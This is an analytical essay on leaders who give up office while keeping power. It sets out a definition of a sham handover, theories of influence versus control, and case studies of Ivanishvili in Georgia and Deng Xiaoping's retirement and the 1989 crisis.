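# Leaving Office While Keeping Power: How to Tell a Real Handover from a Sham

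## Leaving office and giving up power

Heads of government who resign usually lose the power that came with the post. Some keep it, sometimes while telling the public they have given it up. In a sham surrender, a transfer of power is publicly announced, but the former holder can still settle or reverse major decisions, and that person or the new government leads the public to believe otherwise. Suspected cases come from both dictatorships and countries with competitive elections.

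Georgia's 2013 handover is disputed. Bidzina Ivanishvili, a billionaire, founded the Georgian Dream party, led it to victory in 2012 and became prime minister. In November 2013 he stepped down and said he was retiring from politics. A commentator for the Carnegie Endowment (2013) wrote the next month that he had kept his promise to leave the post, though he would presumably keep giving plenty of advice in private. Ivanishvili returned as party chairman from 2018 to 2021, left politics again, and came back in December 2023. According to International IDEA (2023), an intergovernmental body that monitors democracy, analysts and opposition parties said he had remained the country's main decision-maker throughout. The United States sanctioned him in December 2024, when he held no public office. Al Arabiya's *US imposes sanctions on Georgian ex-prime minister, billionaire Ivanishvili* (2024) describes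 him as "widely seen as the country's de facto leader".

Georgian Dream denies that one man governs Georgia. On 9 June 2026 the prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, devoted a briefing to Ivanishvili, by then the party's honorary chairman, and called the claim "completely false", according to JAMnews' *Kobakhidze* (2026). He also said that he often sought Ivanishvili's advice on important decisions and that Ivanishvili's position usually prevailed when the leadership met. OC Media's *Kobakhidze holds briefing to glorify Ivanishvili* reports that he called himself the second-ranking figure in the party. That is a large admission from a sitting prime minister, but it describes 2026, and the evidence for the years straight after 2013 is mostly the judgement of analysts and opponents. A person's view can also prevail because colleagues find it convincing, so a separate test is needed to tell influence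 from control.

### Formal office and real power

A formal office is a post whose holder has legal or written rights to decide. The Russian president, for example, may dismiss the cabinet and dissolve parliament. Real power is the ability to settle decisions in practice, whatever post one holds. When one person holds the top office and another holds real power, the first is the nominal leader and the second is the effective leader.

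The Romans distinguished *potestas*, the legal powers of an office, from *auctoritas*, the personal standing of whoever held it. In *On the Importance of Personal Sources of Power in Politics*, Baturo and Elkink (2017) propose bringing both words back. One of their examples is Augustus, the first Roman emperor, who wrote that he surpassed everyone in *auctoritas* while holding no more *potestas* than his colleagues in each magistracy. This was roughly his legal position, but it left out the legions under his command, his enormous wealth and his vast network of clients. Standing of this kind rests on things an outsider can look for, such as who commands the troops and who owes a career to whom.

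Appointments matter most here, because a president's order has effect only if ministers, generals and prosecutors carry it out. These people belong to the elite, the officials, officers and party figures whose cooperation a ruler needs. A former president who chose both his successor and many of these officials is their patron. They owe him their careers and may feel loyal to him. They may also expect him to return, or to have a say in their next job, and each of them has to guess what the others will do. An official who thinks that most colleagues will side with the patron has good reason to check with him before acting on an instruction the patron might dislike. The new president can legally dismiss such officials, but replacing them takes time and needs the help of other officials from the same network.

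Mexico between the late 1920s and about 1935 fits this description. Plutarco Elías Calles, a former president, dominated three successive presidents while never holding an office higher than minister. Baturo and Elkink attribute his power to his record in the Mexican revolution, his own time as president and the loyalists he had in key posts. His influence ended when a new president, Lázaro Cárdenas, replaced those loyalists with his own people. The dismissals did not change Calles's revolutionary record, which suggests that his power had depended more on his loyalists' posts than on his prestige.

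Leading the ruling party can also let a former leader keep power, because the party nominates people for state posts. Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, gave up the presidency but remained head of the ruling party. Prestige gives a former leader less power if he does not control appointments. Charles de Gaulle held no office in France for most of the years from 1946 to 1958, yet Baturo and Elkink judge that none of the almost two dozen prime ministers of the time matched his personal influence. He had a party, a network of wartime supporters and an unrivalled reputation, but cabinets formed and fell without him, and he governed only after taking office in 1958.

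### What makes a surrender a sham

To count as a sham, a handover must meet three conditions. The leader must present an announced transfer, such as a resignation, a retirement or a swap of posts, as giving up power. The leader must still be able to settle or reverse major decisions afterward. The people involved must also give the public a false account of who holds that power.

A former leader can meet the condition of retained ability even if he rarely uses that ability. A patron who could overturn the successor's decisions but agrees with nearly all of them will seem inactive, so his inactivity is little evidence that he has given up power. Real relinquishment, the opposite of a sham, is a transfer after which the former holder can neither settle major decisions nor take the power back at will. A leader who leaves every decision to the successor but could resume the post whenever he liked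 has therefore not relinquished power.

A leader's claim to have given up power can be false without being widely believed, so what matters is what the leader tells people. New Eastern Europe (2021) reported that when Ivanishvili announced his second departure, many Georgians did not take it at face value.

Several other arrangements also separate title from power without meeting all three conditions. One is an openly declared advisory role, such as the cabinet seat that Lee Kuan Yew kept in Singapore after 1990, which lets the public know that the former leader is still involved. Kobakhidze defends Ivanishvili on these grounds, saying that the honorary chairman has a formally defined political role and takes no part in daily administration or personnel decisions. A declared role can still mislead if officials understate its influence. Global Voices' *In Georgia cabinet reshuffling begins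 after former Prime Minister returns to politics* (2024) reports that when Ivanishvili last returned, Kobakhidze, then party chairman, said the move proved there was "no informal government" and spoke only of advice. International IDEA reported the analyst Gia Khukhashvili's view that the new title was a technical way round the European Union's demand for "deoligarchisation", which many people read as a demand to end Ivanishvili's unofficial control. If Khukhashvili is right, the title disclosed Ivanishvili's role but not the extent of his power, and an honest declaration has to disclose both.

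A staggered handover with a fixed end is also different, because the former leader publicly gives up posts one at a time. Hu Jintao succeeded Jiang Zemin as leader of the Chinese Communist Party in November 2002, as state president in March 2003 and as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, in September 2004. Jiang kept a great deal of power during those two years, but anyone could see which post gave it to him. The end date separates this kind of handover from a refusal to leave. If nobody announces that date in advance, outsiders cannot tell a slow handover from a stalled one until the last post changes hands.

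Under open joint rule, nobody claims to have left office. In the later Roman and Byzantine empires, a senior emperor could appoint a junior one as his successor and govern alongside him until the senior died or stepped down. Co-emperors with equal titles did not always have equal influence. Marcus Aurelius gave his co-emperor Lucius the same legal powers as himself, but the public could see that Marcus was senior because he was older, had been consul one more time than Lucius, and was the only one of them to serve as chief priest.

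Rule through a figurehead is a sham surrender only if someone presents the figurehead as independent. In 2015, two loyalists of Jarosław Kaczyński, who led Poland's Law and Justice party, became president and prime minister while he stayed an ordinary member of parliament. Baturo and Elkink report that most experts and the public understood who was in charge, and that European partners knew when they met Polish leaders that final decisions needed Kaczyński's approval. This was awkward for diplomats, but Kaczyński had not announced that he was giving up any power.

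### How common the separation is

The best available count comes from *Reading The Tea Leaves*, Baturo and Slava Mikhaylov's study of Russian politics under Dmitry Medvedev. They calculate that over a hundred effective national leaders, about 7 per cent of all leaders from 1946 to 2008, ruled from a different political post or from no post at all. They used data on nominal and effective leaders that José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland published in 2010.

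The figure of 7 per cent covers gaps between title and power, only some of which follow a sham surrender. In communist states, the data set usually treats the party's general secretary as the effective leader even where someone else is head of state. Most general secretaries had never announced a departure, and their rank was public. The data set also leaves out some relevant cases, because in democracies it always treats the president or the prime minister, depending on the system, as the effective leader. A party chairman in Kaczyński's position would therefore not appear. Nobody has published a count of sham surrenders, and the 7 per cent figure could overstate or understate how common they are.

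Baturo and Mikhaylov also found twenty nominal leaders who later became effective rulers. One was Joaquín Balaguer, Trujillo's last figurehead president, who held the title from 1960 to 1962. After Trujillo's death, he was president again from 1966 to 1978 and from 1986 to 1996. Dividing twenty by the hundred-odd effective leaders would not give a success rate for figureheads, because one effective leader may use several. Trujillo's first, Jacinto Peynado, became president in 1938 and handed the office to another figurehead in 1940 because of ill health. Trujillo then held the title himself from 1942 to 1952 and, according to the biographical entry *Rafael Trujillo*, ruled until his death in 1961.

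### Why leaders leave in name only

Term limits are the most visible reason for leaving office while keeping power. A term limit is a legal cap on how long, or how many times in a row, one person may hold an office. It removes the person but leaves their appointees in place. Slobodan Milošević, facing the end of his final term as president of Serbia in 1997, stood for the presidency of Yugoslavia, the federation to which Serbia belonged. Power moved with him to the federal post, and loyal lieutenants took the Serbian one. He did this openly, so it was not a sham handover, but it shows that a limit on one office does little to restrain someone who controls the others. When Vladimir Putin became prime minister in 2008, the Russian constitution barred only a third consecutive presidential term, which left room for a placeholder, a successor expected to hold the office for a patron. Following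 the letter of such a rule also spares a leader from having to change or break it in public.

An old leader may have other reasons to leave office, such as wanting fewer duties and a successor who has had practice, but may still want to be able to step in if the successor does badly. Deng Xiaoping was 83 when he left the Chinese party's top bodies in 1987. The wish for a smooth succession can lead to a real handover as easily as to a false one. Baturo and Mikhaylov note that leaders in similar circumstances have often chosen to retire and empower their successors.

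When foreign governments demand that a leader leave office, the leader can resign without giving up much power. In 1947 Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua stepped down under pressure from the United States and installed a figurehead president, Leonardo Argüello. Argüello tried to rule on his own and lasted 26 days. Somoza replaced him with a more compliant man and formally took back the presidency in 1950. Foreign pressure can also give a leader a reason to take an official title. If Khukhashvili's reading of Ivanishvili's return in 2023 is correct, the prospect of European penalties for unofficial rule had this effect on Ivanishvili.

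Fear of the successor may be the hardest motive to remove. A leader who really gives up power depends on the next government for liberty and property, because that government controls the prosecutors and the police. The successor can promise to leave the old leader alone but break that promise once in office, and usually no one can enforce it. A former leader who keeps control does not have to rely on that promise.

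The later career of Irakli Garibashvili, whom Ivanishvili left as prime minister in 2013, suggests what a departing leader might fear. He served again from 2021 to 2024 and then left politics. In January 2026 he was sentenced to five years in prison for corruption, according to Europa Liberă Moldova's *Fostul premier al Georgiei, Irakli Garibașvili, condamnat la 5 ani de închisoare*. Prosecutors charged him with bribery that August. In a letter published in Apsny.ge's *Экс-премьер Ираклий Гарибашвили публикует очередное письмо* (2026), he says that a senior official had earlier pressed him to confess to a new crime so that he could never return to politics, and had spoken of a remaining "1 per cent risk" that he would. The prosecutors deny any coercion and call his claims political speculation. According to their own statement, in Apsny.ge's *Прокуратура согласовала процессуальное соглашение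 для Гарибашвили с Бидзиной Иванишвили* (2026), Garibashvili's brother-in-law had told the head of the security service that Ivanishvili approved of a plea bargain in the case. This secondhand account is weak evidence of what Ivanishvili did, but better evidence that the family thought his approval mattered.

Transparency International Georgia, an anti-corruption group, sees the wider series of arrests as selective justice that grew out of factional infighting, according to *Billionaire Ivanishvili turns against former proteges in Georgia*. Garibashvili may be guilty as charged, and none of this establishes what motivated Ivanishvili in 2013. But Garibashvili, who had twice been prime minister, went from office to prison in under two years, while Ivanishvili, his former patron, held no public office and stayed free.

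## When a former leader's influence amounts to control

Almost every former leader has some influence. Successors ask them for advice, old colleagues call them, and newspapers print their opinions. But in a sham handover, the former leader can still settle or reverse major decisions, so the definition needs a threshold at which influence becomes control.

Four invented former presidents show why it is hard to set the threshold between influence and control. Each retired in favour of a successor he chose. Ames's successor often asks for his advice and often rejects it. Brook's successor always takes his advice, because it is good. Cole has never intervened since he retired, but the generals are his friends and would remove his successor if he asked them to. Drew never intervenes either, but before every major decision his successor's ministers work out what he would want and do it without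 asking him.

Counting how often each man gets his way is the simplest way to compare them, but it can mislead. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a rough test of this kind in *Who Governs?*, his 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut. He counted how often a person pushes through an important policy against opposition, vetoes somebody else's policy, or starts one that nobody opposes. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) quotes this test to criticise it. The test would give Brook the highest score, Ames a modest one, and Cole and Drew zero. Yet Cole could end his successor's presidency with a telephone call, while Brook might have no way to stop his successor if she ignored him.

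### Obedience without orders

Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, described influence like Drew's in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). He observed that people often change what they do because they expect someone to react, so the influence leaves no outward trace. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, who was asked how much public opinion affected foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked most of the evidence. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and they avoided moves they might have to reverse, so the better they predicted reactions, the fewer reversals there were.

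Friedrich also saw this influence in Britain's hesitation before the First World War. Lord Grey, the foreign secretary, kept quiet without being ordered to because he believed that the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it was ready to fight alongside France and Russia.

Under Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, a person or group that has forced the reversal of at least one decision probably influences other decisions in the same setting. To apply this to Drew, an observer would look for an occasion when the ministers misjudged what he wanted, he objected, and they backed down. If that has happened, it is reasonable to suspect that the ministers are obeying him when they later agree with him. If it hasn't, they may simply share his opinions or follow his old policies out of habit.

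One objection is that influence is nearly everywhere under this rule, because politicians anticipate the reactions of voters, trade unions, banks and foreign governments. *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* (Walker, 1966) examines the same reasoning applied to elections, which holds that most citizens have moderate indirect influence because officials keep in mind what voters want, or what they imagine voters want. Walker replies that leaders also help to create the opinions they anticipate. Similarly, the successor's staff could shape Drew's opinions if he got all his news from them. His ministers could also be obeying a wish he does not have. Their caution shows that they think about Drew, but not what would happen if they defied him.

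Bachrach and Baratz described two faces of power. One is winning when a decision is made. The other is keeping a matter from coming up for decision, by sustaining the values and procedures that determine which subjects are safe to raise. If no minister dares to suggest investigating the former president's family, historians will find no vote or veto on the matter.

Bachrach and Baratz took their example from New Haven, where the mayor, Richard Lee, worked with a commission of prominent citizens. Dahl noted that Lee was very good at estimating what the commission would support or reject. The commission did not initiate or veto proposals, and according to Bachrach and Baratz, Dahl took this as evidence that it had almost no power. They thought it could just as plausibly have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose.

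This is a fair criticism of Dahl's method, but it leaves two opposite explanations for the same silence. Dahl had already complained, in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), that the belief that "they" run things can take a form that nobody could disprove. He wanted its supporters to examine a series of actual decisions. Anyone who says that Drew rules should therefore be able to say what evidence would show that he does not. If Drew's complaints and his silence both count as signs of control, the claim cannot be tested.

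A person may also dominate others without knowing it. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that this can happen when nobody has ever seriously challenged the person's position. If Drew sincerely believes that he has retired, he is not lying to the public, although his ministers might be.

### Power that nobody uses

Cole's case raises a different problem, since nobody needs to guess his wishes. His successor may follow policies that are entirely her own, and he may be happy with that, but she depends on his goodwill to keep her office. The philosopher Philip Pettit would therefore say that Cole dominates her. Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even without using it. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the slave depends on the master's goodwill and has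 to be careful not to lose it.

The usual objection is that a mere capacity to interfere is too common to matter much. A large enough crowd could overthrow most presidents, and so could a few army officers who trusted one another. Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is. If Cole would never call the generals, his successor can do everything she could do if he were dead. Pettit's supporters can answer that she cannot be sure of this, and that Cole may change his mind.

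That dispute is about whether the successor is free, but whether Cole's surrender of power is a sham depends on what he can still do. The objection does show, though, that not every ability counts. Cole's counts only if he can use it by his own decision, with a good chance of success and consequences he could accept. A retired general who might start a mutiny, but might just as easily go to prison for it, does not control the government.

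### Advice that wins because the adviser knows more

Brook gets his way more than anyone else in the four cases because of the information he has. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole model this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They point out that a company's board may approve whatever its executives propose, and that a country's president controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

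In the model, a principal has the right to choose one project from several, and an agent studies the projects for her. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one is so bad that neither person is willing to choose blindly. Each can spend time and effort trying to learn what every project is worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and whoever fails learns nothing.

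If the principal knows the projects' values, she picks her favourite. If only the agent knows, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because, on average, it is better for her than doing nothing. The agent then has real authority without formal authority. If neither knows, they do nothing.

Brook's successor can stand in for the principal and Brook for the agent. She is new to the presidency and learns enough to choose for herself with probability 0.3. He governed for years and still has good contacts, so he does so with probability 0.9. If one person's chance of learning does not affect the other's, there are four possible situations.

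| | Brook knows (0.9) | Brook does not know (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Successor knows (0.3)** | 27%: she decides | 3%: she decides |
| **Successor does not know (0.7)** | 63%: his advice settles it | 7%: no project goes ahead |

The new president decides on her own information in 30 per cent of cases. Brook's advice settles 63 per cent (0.7 × 0.9), and neither settles the remaining 7 per cent. Brook, a private citizen, therefore has real authority over more than twice as many decisions as the president.

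If Brook now took back the right to decide, he would settle 90 per cent of cases himself and follow his former successor's advice in 3 per cent, and 7 per cent would still go undecided. The change of office affects only the 27 per cent of cases in which both of them know enough to choose. Aghion and Tirole make the general point that formal authority matters only when both sides are informed, which happens with probability *E* times *e*.

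Even in the 27 per cent of cases where the two know enough to disagree, they may prefer the same project. In a simple version of the model, only two projects are worth considering. If the chance that both people prefer the same one is 0.8, they disagree in 20 per cent of that 27 per cent, or 5.4 per cent of all cases. The successor wins all these disagreements because she has the right to decide and nobody in the model can punish her for using it. In another 12.6 per cent of cases, she approves a project that she would have turned down if she had known more.

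Brook's record of success is therefore weak evidence of control. His successor defers to him because she knows less than he does, and she can stop when she learns more. Real authority, as Aghion and Tirole use the term, includes this kind of deference, so it is broader than the control that makes a surrender a sham.

Her dependence could last a long time, though. In the model, the benefit to the principal of learning more is proportional to 1 − *αe*, where *α* measures how well the agent's favourite project suits her. With *α* at 0.8 and *e* at 0.9, extra effort to learn the facts is worth 28% of what it would be if she had no adviser. New presidents are also usually overworked and face urgent deadlines, which further reduces her chance of forming her own view.

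Brook may also prefer his successor to know less. Aghion and Tirole show that an agent without formal authority gains from a better-informed principal only if the chance that he will like her choice is greater than his own chance of being informed. For Brook, the chance of liking her choice would have to be more than nine in ten. Otherwise he has a reason to keep useful facts to himself. If he stops the intelligence service from briefing her, or tells officials which files she may see, he is no longer relying on the quality of his advice. Her position therefore depends partly on whether she can get a second opinion.

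### Decision rights on loan

Aghion and Tirole's successor can refuse advice without losing her job. Many patrons cannot or will not give their successors that assurance. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) assumes that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. No contract can remove that right, so formal authority exists only at the top of an organisation. The boss can still promise to let a subordinate's decisions stand, but this only lends the subordinate the right to decide, and the boss can take it back.

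No court will enforce the promise, so it lasts only while keeping it serves the boss's interests. Economists call such an agreement a self-enforcing or relational contract. In the simplest case, one broken promise ends subordinates' trust for good. Let *G* be the most the boss could gain by overruling a single decision. Let *D* be what the boss gains each year because subordinates who trust the promise put more effort into their proposals. If the boss discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, the promise holds when *G* is no greater than *D/r*, the present value of those yearly gains.

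Suppose that trust is worth 2 units a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent. Future trust is then worth 20, and the boss will accept any decision that causes a smaller loss than that. A boss who expects to leave soon cares less about the future. At a discount rate of 50 per cent, future trust is worth only 4, and many more decisions are worth overruling. According to Baker and colleagues, the boss's information also matters because it affects the temptation to break the promise. For example, a boss who never learns that a proposal will cause a loss has no temptation to stop it.

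The model fits a former leader who lets the successor govern for years and then intervenes over one very large issue, because no earlier dispute was important enough to justify intervening.

Unlike a boss, a retired ruler can no longer lawfully cancel a decision or dismiss anyone who carries it out anyway. He has to persuade people who still hold office to act for him. His generals would have to disobey their lawful commander, and his successor could meanwhile dismiss them. A boss who breaks a promise loses some trust, but a retired ruler who tries to break one may also fail and then lose his freedom.

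A retired ruler's ability to take back power can weaken as the successor fills posts with people loyal to her, because fewer officials then owe their careers to him. A boss's legal right to take back delegated authority does not weaken when subordinates hire new staff. And if the retired ruler has told the public that he has given up power, intervening openly shows that this was untrue, a risk a boss does not face.

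Aghion and Tirole's idea of contingent delegation takes the drawbacks of intervening into account. The principal hands over a decision but can take it back at some loss, as when a legislature impeaches a president. Suppose Cole would lose 10 units by intervening, through damage to his reputation and the risk of failure. He would let his successor win a dispute worth 3 and intervene in one worth 30. She could therefore win many small disputes while Cole kept control of the largest decisions. His retirement becomes real when he would lose more by intervening than he could gain on any issue.

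### Who would win a disagreement

By these arguments, a former leader has control if he would usually win a disagreement with his successor over a major decision they both care about, even when she understands the issue and wants to refuse him.

The former leader and the successor must both care about the issue, because people give way easily on things that do not matter to them. A president who lets her predecessor choose the design of a new banknote might still refuse to let him choose the defence minister. Likewise, a former leader who says nothing about trade policy may simply not care about it. The successor must also understand the issue, because otherwise she may be deferring to better information, as Brook's successor does. The word "usually" is there to exclude a former leader who could win only by taking a desperate gamble.

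Ames is below the threshold if his successor has rejected his advice on matters he cared about. Refusals on small things are weak evidence. Brook is also below it if his successor could get advice elsewhere and would keep her office after rejecting his. Cole is above it because he would win a dispute over whether his successor remains president, which matters to both of them. He could therefore also threaten her over other decisions.

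Whether Drew has influence or control depends on what his successor's ministers would do if she gave an order he would hate. If they would carry it out, he has only influence, and they have been following him out of respect or habit. If they would delay and phone him first, he has control, even if he has never asked for it.

A former leader's control can vary between policy areas and change over time. He may be able to overrule his successor on the army but have no power over taxes. Plutarco Elías Calles's influence would have amounted to control while he dominated three Mexican presidents, but not after Lázaro Cárdenas had replaced his loyalists.

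Dahl's complaint applies to this threshold too, because observers cannot see a disagreement that never happens. But some disagreements do happen, and a successor can provoke one on purpose. One clear defeat for the former leader, on something he badly wanted, is better evidence that he has lost control than years without a quarrel. If he clearly defeats a determined successor, that is strong evidence that he still has control, and under Friedrich's rule it also changes how observers should interpret the quiet years that follow.

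In Georgia, the relevant evidence would be a major decision on which Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze knew the facts and wanted a different outcome than Bidzina Ivanishvili did.

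## Deng Xiaoping: a final say without a top post

China in 1989 provides the kind of evidence that Georgia lacks. Zhao Ziyang, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, disagreed with Deng Xiaoping over how to respond to student protests. Deng had already retired from the party's leading bodies. Both men knew the facts and cared a great deal about the outcome. Deng prevailed, and Zhao lost his post and spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

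Deng led China from 1978, but from then until his death in 1997 he was never general secretary, the party's highest post, or state president or premier. A 2017 ChinaFile essay called his rule "the worst kept secret in Chinese politics". He did, however, sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of people who take the party's main decisions, and he chaired both Central Military Commissions, the party's and the state's. The two commissions usually have nearly the same members, and chairing the party's is traditionally the most powerful position in the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deng Quits Last Post in Step to Transfer Power* (November 1989). Deng gave up these posts in three steps.

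| Date | What Deng gave up | What he still held |
|---|---|---|
| November 1987 | His seats on the Central Committee and the Politburo Standing Committee | The chair of both military commissions |
| November 1989 | The chair of the party's military commission | The chair of the state's military commission |
| Spring 1990 | The chair of the state's military commission | No major post |

Deng openly commanded the army for the first two years of his retirement. But the public did not know what Zhao had asked the Central Committee to accept. The committee, which has fewer than 300 members and alternates, formally chooses the party's leaders.

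### The request of November 1987

Before he retired, Deng was already settling the largest questions at his own house. Wu Yulun describes one case in an essay in New Century Media's *The Last Secret* (2019), a collection of internal party papers from June 1989. In August 1986 Deng told other veteran leaders that he had misjudged Hu Yaobang, then general secretary. Student demonstrations followed that winter. On 4 January 1987 Deng gathered a few colleagues at home, passed round Hu's letter of resignation and said they should accept it. Nobody objected. Under the party's constitution the decision belonged to the Central Committee, but an enlarged meeting of the Politburo approved it instead. Chen Yun, another veteran, took care to declare the procedure lawful. Zhao Ziyang wrote later that Deng never took such matters seriously.

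That autumn a party congress confirmed Zhao as general secretary, and Deng's generation left the Central Committee. ChinaFile reports that the old men's interference in daily business had become intolerable even to Deng. At the new committee's first meeting, Zhao said that Deng had been "at the helm" since 1978 without leading the party in name, and that the party still needed him there. On behalf of the Standing Committee, he asked that the leaders keep consulting Deng on major problems and that Deng still be able to convene their meetings. The members applauded warmly, and Zhao thanked them for their endorsement without holding a vote.

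Later accounts often call this a secret resolution, though neither word fits the published text well. No party rule backed the arrangement, and Zhao does not appear to have presented it to the meeting as a great secret. His audience in 1987 was probably similar in size to the Central Committee meeting of June 1989, which 276 members and alternates attended. The arrangement stayed out of public view because the party did not publish it.

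The wording also does not define a major problem, so a general secretary could in principle have kept a matter to himself by treating it as minor. Deng's right to convene meetings largely made up for this. The passage that ChinaFile quotes does not oblige the leaders to follow Deng's advice, but in June 1989 Zhao referred to the arrangement as if it also gave Deng the last word. Either the full record contains such a clause or the leaders took Deng's final say for granted.

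Andrew Nathan, in *Politics*, a review of the year 1988, describes how decisions were reached. In January Zhao took Deng a plan to open the whole coast to foreign-run export industries. Deng approved it, and the Politburo endorsed it on 6 February because he supported it. Economists were still arguing over whether to free prices before reforming state enterprises when Deng told the visiting president of Ethiopia, on 22 June, that China was already freeing them. The remark became policy, and Zhao asked the economists to work out the details. Inflation then accelerated, reaching an official 18.5 per cent by the end of the year, and a strong public reaction forced the government to reverse the policy in the autumn. A ruler with every title would have faced the same inflation, so the reversal is little evidence that retirement had weakened Deng.

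Deng's 1987 retirement meets two of the three conditions for a sham surrender, because he announced a departure and could still settle major decisions. It is less clear whether it meets the third, that someone gave the public a false account. The party published the retirement but left out the request that went with it, which hid the arrangement more than it hid Deng's power. He openly kept control of the army, and Nathan, a foreign scholar, could describe him as the top decision-maker in "semi-retirement".

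### What Zhao told Gorbachev

Deng's role became a public grievance in the spring of 1989. Hu Yaobang died on 15 April, and the students who gathered in Beijing to mourn him soon asked for a free press and for officials' incomes to be published. Zhao wanted to calm them through talks, and Deng at first agreed. On 23 April Zhao left for a visit to North Korea. The next evening the premier, Li Peng, chaired a meeting that took a much harder view of the protests, and Deng endorsed that view on 25 April. A *People's Daily* editorial on 26 April called the protests "turmoil". Li circulated Deng's remarks widely, and people began to compare Deng to Cixi, the empress dowager who had dictated matters of state to the emperor from behind drapes.

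On 16 May Zhao received the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. *Excerpts from Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and Zhao Ziyang* (1989), taken from Gorbachev's memoirs, records Zhao telling him that the first meeting of the new Central Committee had decided to turn to Deng as leader "in all big questions", and that the party had not published this decision. Chinese television carried the remark. Students put up protest placards the next day, according to Radio Free Asia's *Behind the Scenes of China's 1989 Student Movement*. Deng's family felt betrayed, and ChinaFile reports that his daughter Deng Nan berated Zhao for an hour.

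Zhao's critics thought he had pointed the crowd at Deng to save himself. He defended himself in a speech to the Central Committee on 23 June, which New Century Media reprints. He said he had told foreign party leaders about the decision several times since 1987, most recently Kim Il Sung in April. He also wanted to answer people who claimed that the Standing Committee broke party rules by reporting to Deng. He said the mayor of Beijing had explained the decision to university staff in April, with good results. Zhao himself had explained it to workers and union officials two days before Gorbachev arrived, and he named three senior colleagues who had been in the room. He said he had deliberately not told Gorbachev about Deng's right to convene meetings and have the last word. He said he had not expected to hurt Deng, and he accepted full responsibility. In his memoir he added that he had wanted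 to make clear that Deng's own meeting with Gorbachev was the one that restored relations between the two parties.

Zhao was defending himself, so his account of his own motive deserves some caution. His factual claims are stronger, because he made them in front of people who could have checked them with the colleagues he named. They show that parts of the party, some university staff and several foreign governments had heard of the arrangement before 16 May. His careful omission means that the remark was deliberate, but it also suggests that he was not trying to expose Deng, since he would then have had little reason to leave out the most damaging parts.

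Joseph Fewsmith, in *What Zhao Ziyang Tells Us about Elite Politics in the 1980s*, finds that even people sympathetic to Zhao have struggled to explain the remark, and that many observers in China saw it as an attempt to pressure Deng. Students had been on hunger strike since 13 May, and Zhao gave them someone to blame by saying that Deng made the big decisions. Zhao wrote to Deng on 28 May to say he had meant to protect Deng's image but, according to the 8964 Museum, received no reply.

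The disclosure probably confirmed an existing break between Deng and Zhao. Li Peng's diary for 11 May records a message from Deng's secretary telling Li to resist pressure from outside and from within, and Zhao was the main source of pressure from within. Two days later Zhao proposed dialogue with the students and more openness in government. By Li's account, Deng answered that he was very tired and could not hear what Zhao was saying.

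### Martial law and Zhao's removal

Zhao asked to see Deng alone, but on 17 May Deng summoned the whole Standing Committee to his house, along with the state president, Yang Shangkun. According to Fewsmith's summary, which follows Zhao's memoir, Li Peng and Yao Yilin blamed Zhao for the crisis, Hu Qili supported him, and Qiao Shi took neither side. Yang, who had previously opposed martial law, now raised it as a possibility. Deng ruled that the editorial had been right, that Zhao was at fault, and that Li, Yang and Qiao would carry out martial law.

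On this account, the five members of the party's highest decision-making body split two to two, with one undecided, and Deng, who was not a member, decided for them. However, Hu Qili told the party in June, in a compulsory self-criticism, that he had gone along with a majority at the meeting without really agreeing. That may have been the safest version to give. Zhao later told an interviewer that Deng might have imposed military control even if all five members had disapproved.

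Some of Deng's power still came from office. The Soviet record of the summit, *Gorbachev visit to China*, lists him as chairman of both military commissions, so his command of the troops was lawful. His deputy Yang had moved 1,500 soldiers into Beijing by the night of 21 April. Wu could not establish whether anyone told Zhao, although Zhao ranked above Yang on the party's commission. But chairing the commissions gave Deng no right to settle a dispute inside the Standing Committee or to choose the next general secretary. By 19 May, Deng had told the Standing Committee and the veterans that Jiang Zemin, the party chief in Shanghai, would replace Zhao. Li's diary quotes Deng the same day as saying that the split looked like one between Li and Zhao but was really between Zhao and himself.

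Beijing residents stopped the first columns of troops on 20 May. On the night of 3 June the army advanced on Tiananmen Square and opened fire, killing hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. According to ChinaFile, Deng authorised the violence. Li Peng wrote fifteen years later that Deng and other veterans had supported the party and government in taking "decisive measures". Li, whom many called the Butcher of Beijing, had an obvious interest in saying so. Wu considers Deng's exact role still unclear. The evidence that Deng decided on martial law is better than the evidence about who gave which orders on 3 June.

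The Central Committee dismissed Zhao on 24 June. This time the party used the proper body, perhaps partly because Jiang, according to Li's diary, had told Li repeatedly that he would not accept the post by the procedure used to replace Hu Yaobang with Zhao. But the vote only ratified a choice that Deng had announced five weeks earlier. When he accepted the post, Jiang told the committee that the new leaders would not bother the veterans with everyday work but could still turn to Deng on major issues. In substance he was renewing the 1987 request.

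### Power without any post

Deng's letter resigning from the party's military commission is dated 4 September 1989, and the official news agency published it on 9 November. He wrote that he looked forward to completing the handover to a younger generation as soon as possible, and that the leaders around Jiang were already working effectively. He said he would also leave the state military commission, a step that needed the approval of the National People's Congress, the legislature.

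Deng's exit may not have gone entirely as he wished. Chinese with access to high-level information told the Los Angeles Times that Deng wanted Yang Shangkun, who was 82, to retire with him, and that Yang wanted the chair for himself. Jiang got the chair, Yang became his first deputy, and Yang's younger brother Yang Baibing also joined the commission. Jiang had few ties to the army, and all the other key members were military men.

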